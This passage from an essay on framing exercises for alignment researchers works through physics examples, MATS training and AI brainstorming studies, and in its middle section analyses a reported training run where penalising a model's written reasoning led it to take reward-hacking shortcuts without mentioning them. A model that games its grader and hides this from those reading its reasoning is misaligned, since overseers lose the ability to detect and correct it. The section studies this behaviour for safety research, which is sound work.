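Most frames will fail at one of these lines. The market example fails at the second, because nobody can measure who is winning until someone defines winning. The jazz example fails at the third, because there is no fast or slow process to ignore. Finding this out takes only a few minutes, so a long list adds little work.

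The last step is to compare the predictions and look for a situation to observe in which they differ. If two frames lead to the same predictions in every situation, the theorist can't choose between them by observation, but both may still be worth keeping.

### One ball, two calculations

In *The Character of Physical Law*, his 1964 lectures, Richard Feynman said that any good theoretical physicist knows six or seven representations of the same physics, and he described three for gravity. In Newton's, every mass pulls on every other mass across a distance. In the second, each point in space has a number called the potential. In empty space, the potential at a point is the average of the potential on a small sphere around it, so there is no need to consider distant objects. The third compares whole paths. An object takes the path with the smallest action, which is its kinetic energy minus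 its potential energy, added up over the time of the journey.

A small calculation shows how Newton's version and the path version arrive at the same answer. A one-kilogram ball leaves someone's hand and comes back two seconds later. Gravity changes its speed by 10 metres per second every second. In Newton's version, the ball has one second to lose all its upward speed, so it starts at 10 metres per second, averages 5 on the way up and reaches a height of 5 metres. For the path version, imagine the same arc stretched or flattened so that the ball reaches 5a metres. The action is then

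S = (100/3)(a² − 2a).

It is zero for a ball that never leaves the hand (a = 0) and for one that rises to 10 metres (a = 2). It is lowest at a = 1, which again gives 5 metres.

We can't tell these versions apart by measuring the ball. But Feynman argued, and repeated in his 1965 Nobel lecture, that they are psychologically different for someone looking for new laws, because each suggests different changes. A physicist who thinks in forces may try a new force. Feynman started from the action and arrived at a version of quantum mechanics that adds up contributions from every possible path.

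The mathematician William Thurston gave a similar example in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), which lists many ways to understand the derivative of a function. It can be a ratio of infinitely small changes, a rule for manipulating symbols, the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or what one sees of the curve through stronger and stronger microscopes. For the function x² at x = 3, the symbolic rule gives 2x = 6. The approximation is more useful to someone cutting a square tile with sides of 3 centimetres, who can use it to estimate that making the sides 0.01 centimetres too long adds about 0.06 square centimetres to the area.

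Thurston insisted that this was a list of ways of thinking, and that the differences start to disappear when someone defines each one precisely. He also remembered that each had once been new to him, and that he had spent a good deal of effort practising with it and reconciling it with the others. Evidently, he did not learn them all at once just by knowing that they were equivalent.

Physicists and mathematicians can prove that such versions agree. Alignment researchers rarely have such a proof, and two frames for a model's behaviour may contradict each other, so the researchers depend more on the last step of the procedure.

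### When a penalty reached the model's reasoning

An accident at Google is a good case to practise on. Models such as Google's Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Sometimes a model gets a high score by a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that passes the tests without doing the job.

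In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

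These percentages measure different things. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 percent is the relative fall in how often hacking-related terms appeared. The other two figures are shares of all reward hacks, at the beginning and at the end of training. According to the same passage, however, features of the solutions that tend to go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The run was small and not part of any production model.

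To see how these fit together, suppose there were 100 hacks at the beginning and hacks became more common at the same rate as those features.

| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 |

Unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only 10 percent, so something else must explain the much larger fall in vocabulary. Perhaps the model used fewer such terms each time, or stopped using them when it considered and rejected a shortcut.

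Someone who misread the 61 percent as a fall in openly mentioned hacks would conclude that about 35 of them were left. If these made up 63.6 percent of the total, the model would have committed only 54 hacks. The penalty would seem to have cut cheating by nearly half, when cheating had probably increased.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, and the hacking vocabulary stayed roughly constant throughout. Since ordinary training didn't cause a drop, this is good evidence that the penalty did.

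### Four readings

The readings that follow are illustrations of the procedure and do not come from Google. They use four frames from the practicum.

| Frame | Inside the system | What to measure | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The model and what it can find out about the grader | Whether its behaviour depends on who will read the reasoning | How it came to care about reward |
| Selection | All attempts during training, with their scores | How common each kind of attempt is, and its average score | What the model wants, if anything |
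| Stable equilibrium | The model, the grader and the training process | The unmentioned share over time | Variation from one batch of tasks to the next |
| Comparative advantage | The solution and the reasoning, as two parts that can change separately | How much reward each change costs | The order in which things happened |

In the **incentive** frame, the case resembles that of the Indian farmers who added stones to their harvest. The model can detect that mentioning a shortcut lowers its reward, so it doesn't mention it. The next question is what the model has been able to learn about its grader. To test this explanation, Google could give the trained model the same kind of task twice and state in one version that nobody will read the reasoning. If the explanation is right, the model should mention its shortcuts more often in that version. A negative result would be weaker evidence than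 a positive one, because the model may not treat the statement as true.

**Selection** requires no such knowledge. At the beginning, 11.2 percent of hacks already went unmentioned, for whatever reason. These avoided the penalty on the reasoning, so training reinforced them more than the others. Biologists describe such a process with the replicator equation. If a type i makes up a share xᵢ of a population and has fitness fᵢ, while the average fitness is f̄, then

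dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Types that do better than average become more common, and the rest decline. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this general form for language model training, in which the model gradually loses forms of expression that score below average. According to the paper, these can include correct strategies that are hard and specific to one field.

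With only two types of hack, unmentioned (u) and mentioned (m), the average drops out:

d/dt ln(xᵤ/xₘ) = fᵤ − fₘ.

If the penalty is constant, the odds that a hack goes unmentioned therefore grow by the same factor in every equal stretch of training. Over the run, they rose from 11.2:88.8 to 36.4:63.6, a factor of about 4.5. The share of hacks that went unmentioned should have been about 21 percent halfway through. Continuing for a second run of the same length should bring it to 72 percent, and a third to 92 percent.

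The same formula can give a rough idea of what a smaller accident would do. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes, among other incidents, a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of the written reasoning to the reward function and affected three Claude models. If the penalty were as strong as Google's and training lasted as long, but only 8 percent of attempts were exposed, the unmentioned share would rise from 11.2 to about 12.5 percent, a change few developers would notice. This is not an estimate of what happened at Anthropic, because its reward function may not have penalised mentions of shortcuts at all.

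In the **stable equilibrium** frame, the unmentioned share settles at a value that depends on the pressures for and against mentioning a shortcut. The penalty changes the balance, and the share moves towards a new resting value. One pressure opposing the penalty may be that writing a plan down helps the model carry it out, so that hacks without a written plan fail more often. If so, the share should level off well below 100 percent if the penalty continues, and return to about 11 percent if Google removes the penalty and keeps training.

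The constant vocabulary in the comparison run is only weak evidence for this reading, because the vocabulary may have stayed constant simply because nothing disturbed it. A marble stays still on a flat table as well as in a bowl, and the difference shows only when someone moves the marble and sees whether it rolls back.

In the **comparative advantage** frame, the two goals are a high task score and no penalty, and the two things that can change are the solution and the reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it in its reasoning, and training should favour whichever loses less reward. Suppose that on a hard task a shortcut passes 90 percent of the time and an honest attempt 20 percent. Giving up the shortcut lowers the pass rate by 70 points. If leaving the plan out of its reasoning makes the model clumsier and lowers the pass rate by only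 5 points, training should favour leaving it out. On an easy task, where an honest attempt passes 88 percent of the time, giving up the shortcut loses only 2 points, so training should favour that instead. These numbers are invented, but the prediction doesn't depend on their exact values. The penalty should reduce hacking on easy tasks and produce unmentioned hacks mainly on hard ones.

This reading assumes that the model can change its reasoning without changing its solution. Cheng points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. If so, the same accident should have had a smaller effect on an OpenAI model, because leaving something out of its reasoning would hurt its solution more.

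### Where the predictions differ

All four readings fit Google's published figures and predict that the vocabulary stays constant without a penalty on the reasoning. The comparison run is therefore excellent evidence that the penalty causes the vocabulary to change, but it provides almost no evidence about how.

Telling the model that nobody is reading is the clearest way to distinguish the incentive frame from the selection frame. If the grader saw the reasoning in every attempt, training never rewarded the model for behaving differently when unobserved, so selection alone gives no reason to expect a difference. A run in which the grader saw only some of the reasoning would be harder to interpret, because selection could also produce a model that keeps quiet only when someone is reading if the tasks contained any clue about which attempts the grader could read.

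Removing the penalty and continuing to train distinguishes selection from stable equilibrium. If silence has no disadvantage, both kinds of hack now score the same, so the share of unmentioned hacks should stay near 36 percent. If the share falls back, something was pushing against silence all along and the equilibrium frame is right, though selection may still be how the share got there. Comparative advantage can determine which kind of hack scores best on a given task, while selection makes that kind common. These two frames can easily both be correct, so arguing over which is the true explanation would waste time.

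Google could check some of the predictions without training anything. A chart of the unmentioned share at each stage of the run, with separate lines for easy and hard tasks, would show whether the odds grew by a constant factor, whether they were levelling off and whether hard tasks accounted for most of the rise. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth recommends a similar approach to experiments in general. A yes-or-no test of a single hypothesis yields at most one bit of information, so Wentworth prefers to look at the system in a way that would settle the question and might also reveal things nobody had thought to ask about.

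Selection can also be measured directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for identifying which training pressures make a model trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. The researchers say that discussion of such changes currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Someone who favours the selection reading could use a method like this to check whether the penalty was large enough to account for the rise from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

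The answer would affect what developers do. Keeping the grader away from the reasoning is sensible on all four readings. But if the comparative advantage reading is right, developers should also look for tasks on which an honest attempt almost never succeeds, since a shortcut is worth most there. If the incentive reading is right, they have to worry about everything else the model may have learned about who is watching, whether from the penalty or from other sources.

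None of the four explains why hack-like solutions became 26 percent more common. A penalty should make hacks less attractive or have no effect. The likely reason is that shortcuts still earned enough reward on the task itself to be worth the risk, but this would need its own investigation.

### Restating the problem in another field's language

These four frames came from a ready-made list, which may not include the right one. One way to find others is to describe the problem as people in other fields would. An alignment researcher who studies groups of agents advises describing it in the languages of at least two or three fields before trying to optimise anything. The researcher argues that someone who can't do this probably doesn't understand the problem well enough to connect those fields.

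A microbiologist might compare the unmentioned hacks to bacteria that survive an antibiotic. Resistant strains often persist after doctors stop using the drug, even though resistance often slows a bacterium's growth, partly because later mutations reduce that slowdown. This suggests a possibility missing from the equilibrium reading. Hacking without mentioning it may be hard for the model at first and become easier as it gets better at carrying out a shortcut without a written plan. If so, the longer the penalty lasts, the less the unmentioned share would fall after the penalty is removed.

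Someone who works in aviation safety would see this as a reporting problem. In the United States, pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it to a system run by NASA, and if they do so within ten days they can usually avoid a penalty. The system exists because people tend not to report things when they expect to be punished for it. In this frame, the model's reasoning is a source of reports, and the safety worker would want to know how many hacks go unreported even without a penalty. In Google's run, 11.2 percent of hacks went unreported before any penalty was applied.

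The researcher also suggests checking such comparisons by naming what experts in each field know that those in the other don't. Microbiologists know a lot about the disadvantages of resistance and how they change, but have no equivalent of a report. Aviation experts know how to protect reports, but pilots understand the rules and have careers to lose, so their experience fits the incentive reading better than the selection one. Someone who can't name any such difference is probably reducing one field to the other and will lose whatever made the reduced field worth consulting.

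The same researcher has tried this on alignment as a whole. In economic terms, alignment is a principal–agent problem, in which one party wants another to do something but the other has its own aims. Most technical work assumes one human and one AI system. But when political scientists and biologists study how large numbers of people or cells come to act together, they hardly ever find a single principal with a single agent. States use laws to coordinate their members, economies use markets and bodies use chemical signals. Thinking about alignment in these terms raises different questions, such as where one agent ends and the next begins. The researcher admits that negotiating with a far more intelligent agent whose values differ from ours may be basically impossible, but hopes that a sufficiently intelligent collective could make that agent a smaller part of the whole. Someone who assumed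 one human and one AI would not have asked whether such a collective can exist.

### Looking for the closest existing case

Wentworth's Existing Evidence exercise instead starts with a claim or a model, which participants choose. They ask what they would already expect to see in the world if it were accurate, list real cases, and work out what those cases imply about it. Wentworth reasons that experiments are only one way to get information, and that people nearly always have a lot of it before they run any. As in the framing exercises, participants who have thought about a claim for a long time have to find cases unlike any they have considered before.

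In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that two AI systems could debate each other, arguing for different answers to a question in front of a human judge who couldn't work out the answer alone. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. The closest existing parallel is probably a jury trial, in which opposing lawyers try to persuade people with no legal training.

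If opposing arguments were enough to lead such people to the truth, juries should be reliable, but the evidence on this is hard to interpret. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided some 3,500 criminal trials that had gone before a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of them. But both had heard the same lawyers, so a case in which a skilful lawyer misled them all would count as an agreement. We can therefore learn little from the figure about how often either was right.

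The comparison with courts is more useful as a source of questions. Courts rely on rules as well as argument. A judge keeps some evidence from the jury, each side has to give the other certain documents, and witnesses who lie under oath can go to prison. A researcher designing a debate between AI systems can go through these rules and ask what would replace each one. For example, one system might have to show the other its written reasoning, though this would reveal little if the system had learned to leave things out of that reasoning.

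Trials also differ from AI debates in that lawyers are not vastly more intelligent than jurors, so a good record in court would not guarantee that people could judge a debate between systems much more capable than themselves. But a court can seldom be certain that a verdict was correct, and it can't hold the same trial a thousand times. Researchers can rerun an AI debate that often, and they can check the verdicts if they choose questions whose answers they already know.

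## Practising with a partner, human or AI

Someone doing a framing exercise alone can write down "the economy" as a dynamic equilibrium and move on without saying what enters or leaves it, but a partner can ask them to specify this. In 2022 Wentworth had trainees do the exercise in pairs at MATS, a programme that matches new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Language models can now take the partner's place, though experiments on brainstorming suggest that this has some drawbacks.

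### Ten minutes a concept

In the autumn programme, pairs worked through a list of concepts and took turns producing examples. One person had ten minutes to name as many examples of a concept as possible, using only things they had never thought of as examples before. The other person, called the "duck", made small comments, such as asking for a more concrete example. A one-hour session can cover six concepts, three for each person.

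The name comes from programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a rubber duck on the desk. Explaining the bug often helps them find the mistake, even though the duck contributes nothing.

The framing exercise in *MATS Models*, Wentworth's account of the summer programme, is slower. It keeps the three examples and follow-up questions of the *Framing Practicum*, and participants share their results in small groups. The fast version gives more practice at noticing but leaves less time for using the frame afterwards. Two experienced people missed that step when they miscounted red blood cells.

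Information channels, a concept on Wentworth's list, illustrate how little a duck needs to say. Suppose the person's first example is "a restaurant". The duck asks what in the restaurant is the channel, and the person answers that it is the order slips the waiter sends to the kitchen. The duck then asks for one particular slip. If the menu has 32 equally popular dishes, each dish on the slip carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so a slip that lists one dish for each of four seats carries 20 bits. The person may now notice that a real slip carries less, because half the customers order the same thing. Asking whether noise in the kitchen ever garbled the orders might also have been productive, but it would have introduced the duck's idea instead of drawing out the person's own.

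### Why the partner doesn't steer

Wentworth bases the facilitator's role on a claim by Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, that turning a vague intuition into mathematics takes at most two people, the second of whom only facilitates. A facilitator asks for examples, summarises what they have understood and restates the argument. They don't suggest solutions, warn of ways the idea could fail or add ideas of their own.

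People easily lose a half-formed idea. If a partner offers a clearer idea that resembles it, the person may adopt the clearer one and forget what was different about their own. In a framing exercise, a partner who supplies an example also gives the other person no practice in finding one.

*MATS Models* gives its fullest instructions for facilitators in a related exercise, in which one person tries to turn an intuition into a mathematical conjecture. Wentworth's example begins with someone planning a party. Ten people could each be doing many different things that night, and the host wants the one combination that puts them all in the same room. If each person has 20 options, there are 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion, and singling out one takes log₂ 20¹⁰ ≈ 43 bits. The host does it by sending ten invitations with the same time and place. The general claim is that a system's actions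 have to "point in the same direction" to steer the world into a small set of outcomes.

The facilitator's questions change as the claim becomes more abstract. During the story, the facilitator asks their partner what each vague phrase physically refers to. Once there is a general claim, they ask the partner to repeat it slowly, name each important thing in it, and say what kind of thing it is. In this case, the things that point are actions, and the thing they point at is an outcome.

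Then the pair "wiggles" the example to see what can change. The example still works if the host moves the party from Friday to Saturday, as long as every invitation says Saturday. It fails if only five do. So a formal statement is too narrow if it fixes the date and too loose if it allows mixed dates. The facilitator may ask what is free to vary but should let their partner answer.

Wentworth writes that "approximately 100% of people are not annoying enough" as facilitators, and advises them to interrupt and to keep asking for concrete examples.

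The rule against steering has a drawback, since a duck who knows that the kidneys remove salt has to listen to an example about the liver without correcting it. Wentworth doesn't extend the rule to teaching in general. A mentor may point out a mistake or suggest a different frame, preferably explaining the general pattern behind it, but should avoid letting the learner come to rely on this help. A pair can make room for such feedback by letting the duck speak freely after the ten minutes.

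### Border cases and the 80 percent estimate

Wentworth gives two reasons why framing exercises should be useful. One is that looking for new cases builds a template for recognising a concept later, which was already the aim of the *Framing Practicum*. The other is that people who have to avoid familiar examples end up looking at borderline ones, and these show which parts of the concept are essential.

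For example, someone who thinks of a channel as a wire between two people might consider tree rings. They carry information about past rainfall although nobody sent it, so a channel doesn't need a sender. A stopped clock looks more like a channel because its face is designed for people to read, but it always shows the same time, so it carries no information about the actual time. Something is a channel only if what one sees at one end depends on what happened at the other. Someone who has worked this out is better prepared to ask whether developers can learn anything about how a model reached its answer by reading its written reasoning.

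Wentworth also claims that framing exercises alone could probably, in principle, provide 80 percent of the value of "a giant pile of technical knowledge". This would require exercises for all the relevant concepts, tools, models and theorems. If there were 500 of them, ten minutes on each would take 83 hours, less than many students spend on one university course. But somebody would first have to pick out the concepts from every relevant subject and write the exercises, and the *Framing Practicum* covers only eleven concepts.

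The 80 percent figure is a guess. It is plausible for someone who can look up a method whenever they recognise that they need it, but less plausible where recognising a concept takes technical skill. Someone who has never done any linear algebra can hardly notice that a card game is a linear algebra problem, however many everyday examples of addition they have found.

Wentworth admits in *MATS Models* to having no idea how often people should repeat the exercises, or whether they "install the skills in a lasting way at all". Participants reported getting a lot out of doing each one once, but at that point they could judge only whether the session had been interesting and had given them ideas. They could not know whether they would recognise more channels a year later.

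### One trainee's six weeks

The most detailed outside account is *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (Rohan, 2022), a participant's day-by-day record of the autumn training. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. Rohan enjoyed the training overall, but the exercises varied a lot.

| Exercise | Task | How it went for Rohan |
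|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | Find a point about alignment to disagree on, then change partners and find another | Had few views ready to defend |
| Hypercomputer | Write a program for a hard alignment task, assuming a computer that finishes any program instantly | Couldn't think how to start |
| Ball and cup | Work out where a ball will land after leaving a ramp, and put a cup there | Fun, with a couple of interesting lessons |
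| Experiment week | Train a small image classifier and analyse its mathematical properties | Very difficult, and didn't get far |
| Distillation | Learn a mathematical topic just out of reach and explain it in writing | Very good prompt, but didn't finish the writing |
| Boundaries | Define mathematically what separates an agent from its surroundings | Very useful and fun |
| Framing | Give new examples of a concept to a duck | Pretty good, but much better for some concepts than others |
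| Conjecture | Turn an intuitive claim into a formal one and prove it | Exciting, but couldn't find a suitable claim |
| New instruments | Invent a measuring tool that would make alignment easier | Few interesting ideas |
| Text file | Write down everything one knows about alignment | Great, but an hour was too short |

Several exercises stalled because they required material Rohan did not have ready, such as opinions about alignment or examples of how new instruments had changed other sciences. The boundaries exercise was no easier in itself, but beforehand everyone had read an essay by Andrew Critch that explained what a definition of boundaries should be good for. Participants had also prepared for experiment week, but preparation wasn't enough there because Rohan seems to have lacked technical skill.

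Framing requires less preparation because a pair can begin as soon as they agree on a working definition. This may be why it went fairly well for someone new to the field. But it took up only one of about two dozen sessions, so Rohan's good opinion of the whole programme is weak evidence about framing in particular.

Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had needed more time and that different people benefit from different ones, depending on what they already know. It is hard to tell in advance which ones will help a given person, so Wentworth recommended trying them all. Another participant remembered getting stuck on the same exercises as Rohan.

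Wentworth felt that only the conjecture workshop had a flawed design. A conjecture needs assumed properties and others that follow from them. Many participants put an intuitive concept into mathematical form and stopped there, so they had a definition but no claim. In the party example, they would have defined what it means for invitations to point in the same direction without claiming that the party depends on it. Something similar happens in a framing exercise when a solver names a stable equilibrium but never asks what would move it.

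### An apprentice, and no test

Wentworth had tried framing exercises a year earlier with a single apprentice. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) gives the argument for training people. Most organisations test candidates and choose those who already have the skills, which works badly when a job requires many skills. If half of all people pass each test and the skills are independent, only one person in 2ᵏ passes all k tests.

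If a project needs people in the top 1/32 for each of four skills, about one person in a million (32⁴) qualifies, or some 8,000 worldwide. Adding a fifth skill reduces that to about 240, and with seven skills nobody qualifies. Skills tend to occur together, so the real numbers are higher, but Wentworth thinks the correlation is too weak to change the general pattern. Training time grows only in proportion to the number of skills, so if each skill takes a year to learn, seven take seven years.

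If training has such an advantage, it is odd that schools and companies do so little of it. Wentworth suggests that training people systematically requires a test that shows whether the training works. But anyone who has such a test can use it to choose candidates instead, which is usually cheaper.

The apprentice was Aysajan, who had a doctorate in operations research and taught at a Canadian business school. Aysajan had asked on LessWrong whether anyone wanted an apprentice, and began working with Wentworth in May 2021. Wentworth wrote in *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021) that an apprenticeship might succeed where a textbook would not, because experienced people often don't notice which of their habits matter and a learner therefore has to watch them work. The plan was for Aysajan to spend several months on hard problems, mostly outside alignment. The daily discussions behind the *Framing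 Practicum* took place during the apprenticeship.

Wentworth chose not to measure any outcome, expecting that any proxy for success would miss what mattered and that success would be obvious, which it was not. When a reader later asked how it had gone, Wentworth answered that the cycle of practising on hard problems had never really started, partly because Aysajan had too much freedom in choosing them. It would have been better to assign problems at the start.

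Wentworth also concluded that they had done the exercises in the wrong order. They covered a lot of technical material early on through framing exercises, and Wentworth realised only much later that Aysajan needed practice with prototypical examples first. In that exercise, one person reads a difficult text and stops after each sentence to think of a concrete case, while a partner complains that the case isn't concrete enough. Richard Feynman did this when mathematicians told him about a theorem. As they listed its conditions, he imagined a ball that met them all, adding colours or hair as needed, and if the theorem wasn't true of the ball, he told them it was false.

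The order makes sense because a person who reads "a system that returns to the same state" and doesn't picture a marble in a bowl has nothing to compare a new case with. They may still find three examples, but by matching words. A pair that keeps producing vague examples would probably gain more from an hour of this exercise, using a paper's abstract from an unfamiliar field, than from another framing exercise.

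Wentworth had tried about half the exercises in *MATS Models* with Aysajan, so the apprenticeship was useful as a trial of the materials. But the mentor's impression was the only measure of whether they worked, a weakness Wentworth had identified in other training. A LessWrong reviewer of *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* was somewhat optimistic about the MATS training but expected to wait another couple of years before knowing how well it had turned out. The reviewer thought earlier programmes of this kind had mostly attracted people who were already good.

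### A language model as the partner

Few people can find a colleague willing to spend an hour asking them for concrete examples. A language model is always available and can act as the rubber duck, the person giving examples, or a critic.

The duck is the easiest role to arrange with a model. The user tells the model to ask for detail, summarise what it has understood and never contribute an example. The user can also tell it to be as annoying as Wentworth recommends, without worrying about its patience. The user can easily check whether it followed these instructions by reading the conversation afterwards and looking for the first idea that came from the model.

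An AI model can draw examples from some knowledge of nearly every field. It can list equilibria in soil chemistry or contract law for someone who has studied neither. This helps a researcher who needs a frame for a real problem and suspects that one already exists somewhere. It doesn't help someone who wants to get better at noticing examples, because the list removes the need to look for them.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on the research group Epoch AI's own tasks. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

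These faults matter more in some roles than in others. Reusing existing ideas is a drawback for someone who needs a new frame, but not for someone looking for a known one. Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides a little evidence on this too. Models trying to discover a new training method achieved at most 15 percent of the gains from one that people had invented. Relying on first attempts is easier to deal with, because the user can ask for second and third lists that exclude everything on the first. Models' preference for their own work is the most serious fault in a critic, so a model that has proposed a frame shouldn't decide whether it is better than the user's.

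An earlier round of the same evaluation contains a good example of a framing mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

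Anyone could accept that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, but saying "the models can't solve these problems" added an explanation, and it was wrong. Describing one of the failed runs, even to a rubber duck, would have revealed the cause, because the output broke off at the output limit. Researchers who use a model as a partner should ask it what one of the failed runs looked like.

### Working alone afterwards

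Practising with a model might make people better at finding ideas on their own, or it might make them dependent on help. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024). In the first, 460 people thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a bottle, with two minutes for each object. One group saw seven uses from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time. Another saw seven strategies for finding uses, which GPT-4o had based on a brainstorming checklist. The third group had no help. After three objects, everyone played the video game Snake for a minute and then thought of uses for a fourth object without help.

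The people who had seen strategies now had ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had never had help. Those who had seen ready-made uses did about as well as the group without help, but they also seem to have taken little from the model. The model's uses scored 3.25 out of 5 for originality, nearly half a point more than the uses people wrote down while looking at them.

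The second experiment used word puzzles with a single answer. For example, the answer to "shelf", "log" and "worm" is "book", which goes with all three. On the first three puzzles, some of the 640 participants saw the model's answer, some saw lists of words associated with each clue, and some had no help. The answers raised scores while people could see them. Everyone then tried two more puzzles without help. People who had seen the word lists were 10.6 percentage points less accurate on these than people who had always worked alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Having seen the model's answers made no measurable difference to accuracy on these two puzzles.

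To explain why coaching did more harm than giving the answer away, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the coaching took more effort to read and may have tired people out or interrupted their thinking. They also point out that the exposure lasted only a few minutes, so the experiments can't show what months of use would do.

The result for the strategies is more worrying for framing practice, because a list of seven strategies resembles a list of seven frames. But the participants had two minutes to read all seven and apply them to a shoe, whereas someone doing a framing exercise spends at least ten minutes on one frame. The result is a good reason not to have a model suggest many frames at once to someone still learning to use them.

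It provides much less evidence about ducks, because neither experiment included a partner who only asked people to be more specific about ideas they already had. In both, the coach spoke first, supplied material and never reacted to anything the person wrote, which is steering by Wentworth's standard.

The first experiment also gives a reason to be careful with participants' own opinions of a workshop. People who had seen the uses the model suggested found it easier to think of their own for the last object, but their ideas were no more original than anyone else's.

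### When everyone asks the same model

A model can give each person a better idea and still leave a group worse off if it gives everyone the same one. In experiments by Lee and Chung, people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT, and each submitted one idea. The ideas from people using ChatGPT were more original and useful on average. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, reanalyses the data to measure how similar the ideas were.

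One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94 percent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who worked without it were all different. This was a striking case, but HR Dive notes that ideas were consistently less varied with ChatGPT across five experiments.

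Kumar and colleagues found that while people were looking at the model's ideas, the ideas they wrote down were as varied across the group as those of people without help. This is probably because they mostly wrote down ideas of their own, and because each saw only seven ideas, drawn at random from a pool of twenty. A group's ideas probably become more uniform the more its members use what the model gives them.

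A simple calculation shows what this could mean for a field that is looking for a good frame. Suppose that ten researchers each try a different one, and that each frame has an independent 10 percent chance of being useful. The chance that at least one is useful is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

If all ten ask the same model and end up with only two frames between them, the chance that at least one is useful falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. To make up for this, each of the model's frames would need a 41 percent chance of being useful instead of 10 percent, so a moderate improvement in the average idea wouldn't be enough. The loss would be worse in alignment, where researchers still disagree about what to model, than in a field that has settled on a frame and needs people to work out the details.

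Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the overlap was unsurprising, since all the ideas come "from the same underlying distribution". The researchers recommend varying the prompt, using several models and breaking the task into smaller steps. Meincke also suggests that teams come up with their own ideas before using AI.

### Before or after one's own attempt

Someone doing a framing exercise as practice should see a model's examples only after attempting it themselves. None of these studies compared asking a model first with asking it later, so this recommendation follows mainly from the purpose of the exercise. The answer has to be unlike anything the solver has seen, so they can't use any example the model has already shown them.

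Once the solver has made their own attempt, the sameness of the model's ideas becomes useful. The solver can ask the model for twenty examples and look for their own among them. Any that appear are probably what most people would think of. An example that doesn't appear, even with different prompts and models, is either unusual or wrong, and the model can help the solver find out which.

A partner acting as a rubber duck can join from the start, because it adds no ideas that the solver would have to rule out. If an AI model in this role keeps suggesting examples anyway, the solver can work alone for ten minutes and then have the model question the finished list.

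A researcher with a real problem has less reason to wait before asking for suggestions, since they need a good frame and it doesn't matter who finds it. But they may have a vague idea of their own, and a model's fluent suggestion can replace it as easily as a colleague's can. Ten minutes is enough to write down a few candidate frames. The researcher can then ask several models for frames without showing them the list, and combine the results.

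When researchers ask the models to criticise the combined list, they should ask questions with checkable answers, such as whether a prediction follows from a frame or whether anyone has already measured the quantity it depends on. If a researcher asks which frame is best, a model may well choose the one it proposed.

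## Choosing or writing an exercise that gives feedback

A partner can correct a frame only if somebody can tell when it is wrong. In *Deliberate practice for research*, a question on LessWrong, someone working in agent foundations asked how to practise alignment research the way people practise chess or the piano. A pianist hears a wrong note at once, but alignment theorists wait a very long time for feedback and almost never know what the right move was, even after making one.

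### What deliberate practice requires

The term "deliberate practice" comes from a 1993 study of violinists at a music academy. According to Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, practice has to meet four conditions to count:

- A qualified teacher trains the student individually and recommends methods known to work.
- The teacher can communicate a goal, and the student can keep it in mind while practising, such as the sound a piece should have.
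- The student gets immediate feedback on each attempt.
- The student can make repeated attempts, revising each one to get closer to the goal.

Working on your weaknesses without such a teacher is "purposeful practice", while just playing tennis with friends is "naive practice". LessWrong's entry on *Deliberate Practice* points out that the strict version needs a highly developed field, because it depends on experienced teachers. Music academies have had centuries to find out which methods produce good violinists. Alignment theory is far too young for that, so purposeful practice is a more realistic aim. Its main danger is that people can get stuck with bad technique. In a framing exercise, they might get faster at seeing equilibria that aren't there, so exercises that can reveal this mistake are worth looking for.

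### Five sets of exercises

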